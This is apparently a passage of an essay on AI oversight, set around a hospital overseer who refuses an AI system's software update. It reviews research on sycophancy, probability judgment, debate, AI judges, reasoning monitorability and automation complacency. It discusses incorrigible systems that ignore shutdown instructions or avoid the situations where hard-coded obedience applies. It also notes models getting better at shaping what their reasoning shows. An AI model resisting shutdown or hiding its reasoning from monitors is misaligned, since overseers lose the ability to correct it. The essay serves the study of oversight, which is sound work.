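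In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives examples in which a system has no reason to obey because its reward model is wrong. In one, a system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error reduces the human's payoff by 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, more than the maximum possible gain of 2. An instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. If the designers hard-code obedience to that instruction, the human can get an expected value of 0.9, unless the system can avoid the situations in which the instruction works.

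Carey concludes that uncertainty alone could make a system defer only if the system were uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not feasible. Relying on one small component that engineers have verified would be safer. At the hospital, this component could be software that blocks the installation until the overseer approves, regardless of how the AI system assesses her reasons.

Simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) support this caution. The simulated robot infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. It follows an order only if some preference on its list could explain it. When its list lacked features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its list included extra, irrelevant features, it became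 more obedient and still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks how often it can find preferences that would make the order the best choice. If it often can't find any, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

### How language models respond to objections

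Unlike these learners, a language model has probably read about paper backups, even if it doesn't think of them tonight. The overseer can make it aware of them with one sentence. The model then has to give her objection the right weight, and recent experiments suggest that models often don't.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of challenge. In one, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, the model received a note with relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

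| Model | Gave up a correct answer without evidence | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On one set of questions, it cut Llama-3.1's rate of giving in by 33 percentage points, but also cut its rate of correcting mistakes by about 50 points. These models are small and well behind the best current ones, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found related problems in larger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those models stuck to their first answers, yet gave opposing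 advice much more weight than supporting advice.

Newer models don't necessarily respond better to refusals. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their documents couldn't answer, using a search tool that could refuse and explain why. The tool raised the average rate at which three agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer from 24% to 84%. For the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Adding an instruction to their prompt raised it to 17.3%, so they may respond more to an overseer's instructions than to a tool.

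Agents also overlook useful information that nobody points out. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, left complete solutions where agents would find them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On a set of everyday digital tasks, they saw a description of a command that would reveal the solution in over 90% of attempts but used it in under 7%. Some agents may have thought using the solution would be cheating. But more reasoning raised one model's use of the solutions on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%, which suggests inattention was part of the problem.

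None of these experiments involved an overseer who refused an action for a reason the model had missed. The hospital could run a simple one in which the overseer refuses an update in two separate conversations, giving no reason in the first and mentioning the missing printouts in the second. In both, she then asks what the system would recommend on a night when the printouts are back. In the first conversation, the system should ask why she refused. In the second, it should recommend installing the update if it has understood her reason.

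## Whether AI assistance widens what overseers consider

An AI system can help an overseer by telling her about an outcome missing from her list, such as wrong records, or by correcting her estimate for one already on it, such as "outage". Both are useful, but only the first reduces her unawareness, and experiments on AI assistance often report a single accuracy score that doesn't separate them. Older experiments on people working alone show more clearly what goes wrong when a list is too short.

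### Missing branches on a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches. In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing, in a study they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the branches shown probably did not cover all the possibilities.

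Anyone who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column shows how large that category should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
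| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but they did somewhat better than that description suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students who saw the same tree moved about 16%. These groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

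A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. So an overseer with a short list may both underestimate the total risk and divide it wrongly.

The students had presumably heard of ignition trouble but didn't think of it, so they were unaware of it only in the broad sense. The two student groups gave the catch-all, "All other problems", only about a third of what it should have received. Suppose the overseer's reserve for surprises is too small by the same factor, 0.02 instead of 0.06. If surprises are worth −100, she thinks installing is worth 1.92 when it is worth −2.24. Telling her that her list is probably incomplete may not help much, since the students had been told the same thing.

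### How naming an outcome changes its probability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

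s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Spelling out what a hypothesis includes usually raises its support. Suppose "the update works" has a support of 8 and "something goes wrong" has a support of 2, so the overseer gives a probability of 0.2 that something goes wrong. If the AI system replaces "something goes wrong" with "an outage, or mixed-up records", the outage might keep the original support of 2 and the mixed-up records might add 1. The probability that something goes wrong then rises to 3/11, or about 0.27.

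Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by asking 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others' list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors knew that their answers should add up to 100%. The figures for ectopic pregnancy are below.

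| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

Every doctor had heard of appendicitis, yet leaving it off the list lowered the probability they gave to "everything else" by nearly 20 points. The figures are also weak evidence against reverse Bayesianism. Under its ratio rule, gastroenteritis would have fallen to about 19% and ectopic pregnancy to about 12%, but the ratio between them dropped from about 1.6 to 1.1. The evidence is weak because it compares averages from two groups of about 30 people, and nobody in either group learned of a new disease. Unlike in the urn experiments, though, a new item on the list could compete with one old item more than with another.

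Reminding people of what they had forgotten is only part of the effect. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. None of the physicians can have forgotten that a patient might live for another five years. They gave too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about.

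The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto put a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% when asked about survival, and the same patient's chance of dying at 21% when asked about death. So people were neglecting alternatives that nobody had spelled out, rather than simply inflating whatever they had to evaluate.

The length of the list also affected what the students would do. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids. Both versions of the case said that many diagnoses were possible, but one gave only sinusitis as an example and the other gave five examples. Of those who read the short version, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. An AI system that names more possible faults could change an overseer's verdict in the same way, even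 if she already knew about all of them.

The higher figure may be too high, even though it comes from a fuller list. In Tel Aviv, all four groups gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues describe how leaders in recombinant DNA research told the public about remote risks of contamination and soon regretted it, because discussing the dangers made them seem real. If the hospital's evidence supported a credence of 0.02 in wrong records, and hearing about them in vivid detail raised the overseer's credence to 0.06, the disclosure would lead her to refuse an update she should accept.

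Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than comparing one specific possibility with a vague remainder. At the hospital, a system that lists the ways the update could fail should therefore describe the old software's faults in as much detail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) report in *Fault Trees* that people thought a branch more important when it was split in two. The overseer may likewise worry more about "mixed-up allergies" and "mixed-up doses" than about "mixed-up records", although they are the same fault.

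A longer list can also make people less worried. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. Support theory as Tversky and Koehler stated it can't explain this. One plausible reason is that unusual examples draw attention away from common ones. If so, a system that describes the risk as "a leap-second error, a cosmic ray, or some other fault" might leave the overseer less worried than one that just says "a fault", even though every example is a real possibility.

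### Debates, critiques and forecasts

Recent experiments on AI help have mostly measured whether people reach better answers. In one form of help, debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. It compared each judge's answers with what that judge believed before the debate, so that people who already knew the answer did not make debate look effective. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and those who started less confident gained more.

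The paper also reports that the benefit extended to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so the result is not evidence of a real gain. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate helped significantly in some settings and reduced accuracy in others. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues. According to their titles, neither one round of debate nor two helped people answer hard reading questions.

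Better accuracy shows that people judged the answers better, but not that they thought of anything new. Debate may work partly by raising possibilities they hadn't considered. If one model argued for installing the update and another argued against it, the second would have a reason to mention wrong records. But neither would mention the missing printouts if both were copies of the hospital's system.

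Forecasting experiments measure judgment in a similar way. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that people who could consult a language model made more accurate forecasts than a control group, even when the researchers had told the model to give overconfident advice. But the researchers had written the questions in advance, so participants did not have to think of events that the questions left out.

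Written critiques come closer to what the overseer needs. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. This widened what people considered, since the flaws were not on anyone's list beforehand. But summaries are an easy case, because a reader can check an alleged flaw against the original text in a minute or two. The overseer would need a technician and perhaps several days to check the claim that an update may mix up records.

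Reading the same critique can also make people's opinions more alike. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average changed little, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. All four people found the task easier than writing a full review.

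This could be chance, since there were only four people and one critique, but the paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored them. If it did, a committee of overseers who all read the AI system's list first would look more unanimous than it should.

A better test would record what people had thought of before they saw the AI's list. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out such a design for 50 students reviewing research. After each student's review is locked, half receive AI feedback and the rest keep working alone for the same length of time. The control group is essential because people may notice more on a second look even without AI. The study also counts false alarms, so feedback that makes students suspicious of everything would not count as a success.

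*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference that used an easier method, a questionnaire asking whether a review raised points the reader had not previously considered. The answers are less reliable because an objection often seems obvious once somebody has made it.

The same design could test how overseers revise their beliefs. Researchers would ask overseers for their credences in "works" and "outage", have the AI system raise the possibility of wrong records, and ask again. That would show whether the ratio between the first two credences changes, and how much the credence in wrong records depends on how the system describes the fault.

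### Shared blind spots

An AI system widens what an overseer considers only when it lists possibilities she would have missed. If many overseers consult similar systems, each may have a longer list while the group considers fewer possibilities overall. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a similar pattern in fiction. Some writers in the study received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those written without that help, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Listing software faults is very different from writing short stories, so this result is only a reason to look for the same effect among overseers.

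Evidence on AI systems checking AI work is more direct. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on office tasks and had five models judge whether the agents' attempts succeeded. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed attempts. The judges caught 82% of attempts that failed at least four of the benchmark's checks, but only 32% of those that failed just one, which made up most of the failed attempts.

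The judges were worst at catching their own model's failures. Compared with the other judges, each caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of its own model's failures than of other models' failures. If a different company's model would notice half of the faults that the hospital's system had overlooked, a gap of this size would mean that a second copy of that system would notice only between a sixth and a quarter of them. Both figures are rough, because failing an office task is not the same as leaving out a possibility.

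Safety engineers have long worried about this kind of overlap. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, whose five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent. Their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. For similar reasons, Shah and colleagues recommend that different people build and test a safety measure.

Using a model from another company may not be enough to widen what overseers consider. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on which proposal came first. They also tended to favour proposals that were specific, open about their procedures and conventional, even when the flaw lay in those features. If models from different companies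 all favour conventional practice, they will overlook the same things when that practice is wrong. The paper adds that real proposals are harder to judge, since they may have several flaws and come without a sound version for comparison.

So the hospital might do better to ask someone whose information comes from an entirely different source. A nurse who worked through the last outage would think of the printouts at once, even if she knew nothing about software.

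### What people and AI systems missed in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The AI system thought of a possibility that had not occurred to the people with the most reason to think of it.

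Mathematicians could accept the proof without having thought of the construction themselves, because OpenAI also provided a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. That check is enough because a proof is finished when every step follows from earlier ones, but no program can check that the overseer's list of what might go wrong tonight is complete.

AI systems still get some questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, built from ones that some model had previously failed. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so most of these mistakes have little to do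 with overlooked possibilities.

The inconsistency matters more to the overseer than the errors themselves. If the system mentions the printouts tonight, she may be tempted to stop thinking about them herself. But it may omit them next week, when someone words the request slightly differently. She would need to see it raise them many times, in varied situations, before she could safely drop them from her own list.

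### Reading what the system has considered

The system may also have considered a possibility that it doesn't mention in its request. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer who reads it might learn that the records could be wrong. Informed oversight would be much easier if this always worked.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace written reasoning yet.

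One alternative is to look at a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it hard to explain completely how the company's models work. It has had more success translating their internal activity into ordinary text, as Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

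With either method, if wrong records appear in the system's reasoning, the overseer learns of an outcome she had missed and can ask about it. If they don't appear, the system may still have considered them without writing anything down. Even a perfectly faithful record would not include the printouts, so she should use the written reasoning to add to her list, not to confirm that the list is complete.

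### Whether overseers keep thinking for themselves

An overseer who relies on the system's list may gradually stop making her own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills needed to supervise them. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as the system does more, and so is poorly prepared when she has to step in.

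They describe several ways this happens with AI agents. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If the hospital's overseer did the same, they would assume that the system's request lists every possible outcome.

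This position paper relies on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and is more about skills and attention than unawareness. But the students with the shortened fault trees had the same trouble after looking at a single diagram, so it would be surprising if months of reading an AI system's lists had no effect.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and give them practice at the underlying work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing oversight among several people. In their framework, someone reviews individual decisions as they happen, developers look for patterns across many decisions, and compliance officers enforce the rules. They don't discuss unawareness, but this arrangement should help with it, because a developer who sees a month of updates may notice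 a kind of fault that never stands out on a single night. They also acknowledge that nobody yet understands what makes human oversight effective.

As a simple precaution, the overseer could write her own list before she opens the system's request. A log of these lists would help her estimate how often she is surprised and let the hospital compare her lists with the system's. If the system regularly names faults that she missed and that later occur, it is widening what she considers. If her own lists get shorter every month, she is leaving that work to the system, and the next missing printout may go unnoticed.
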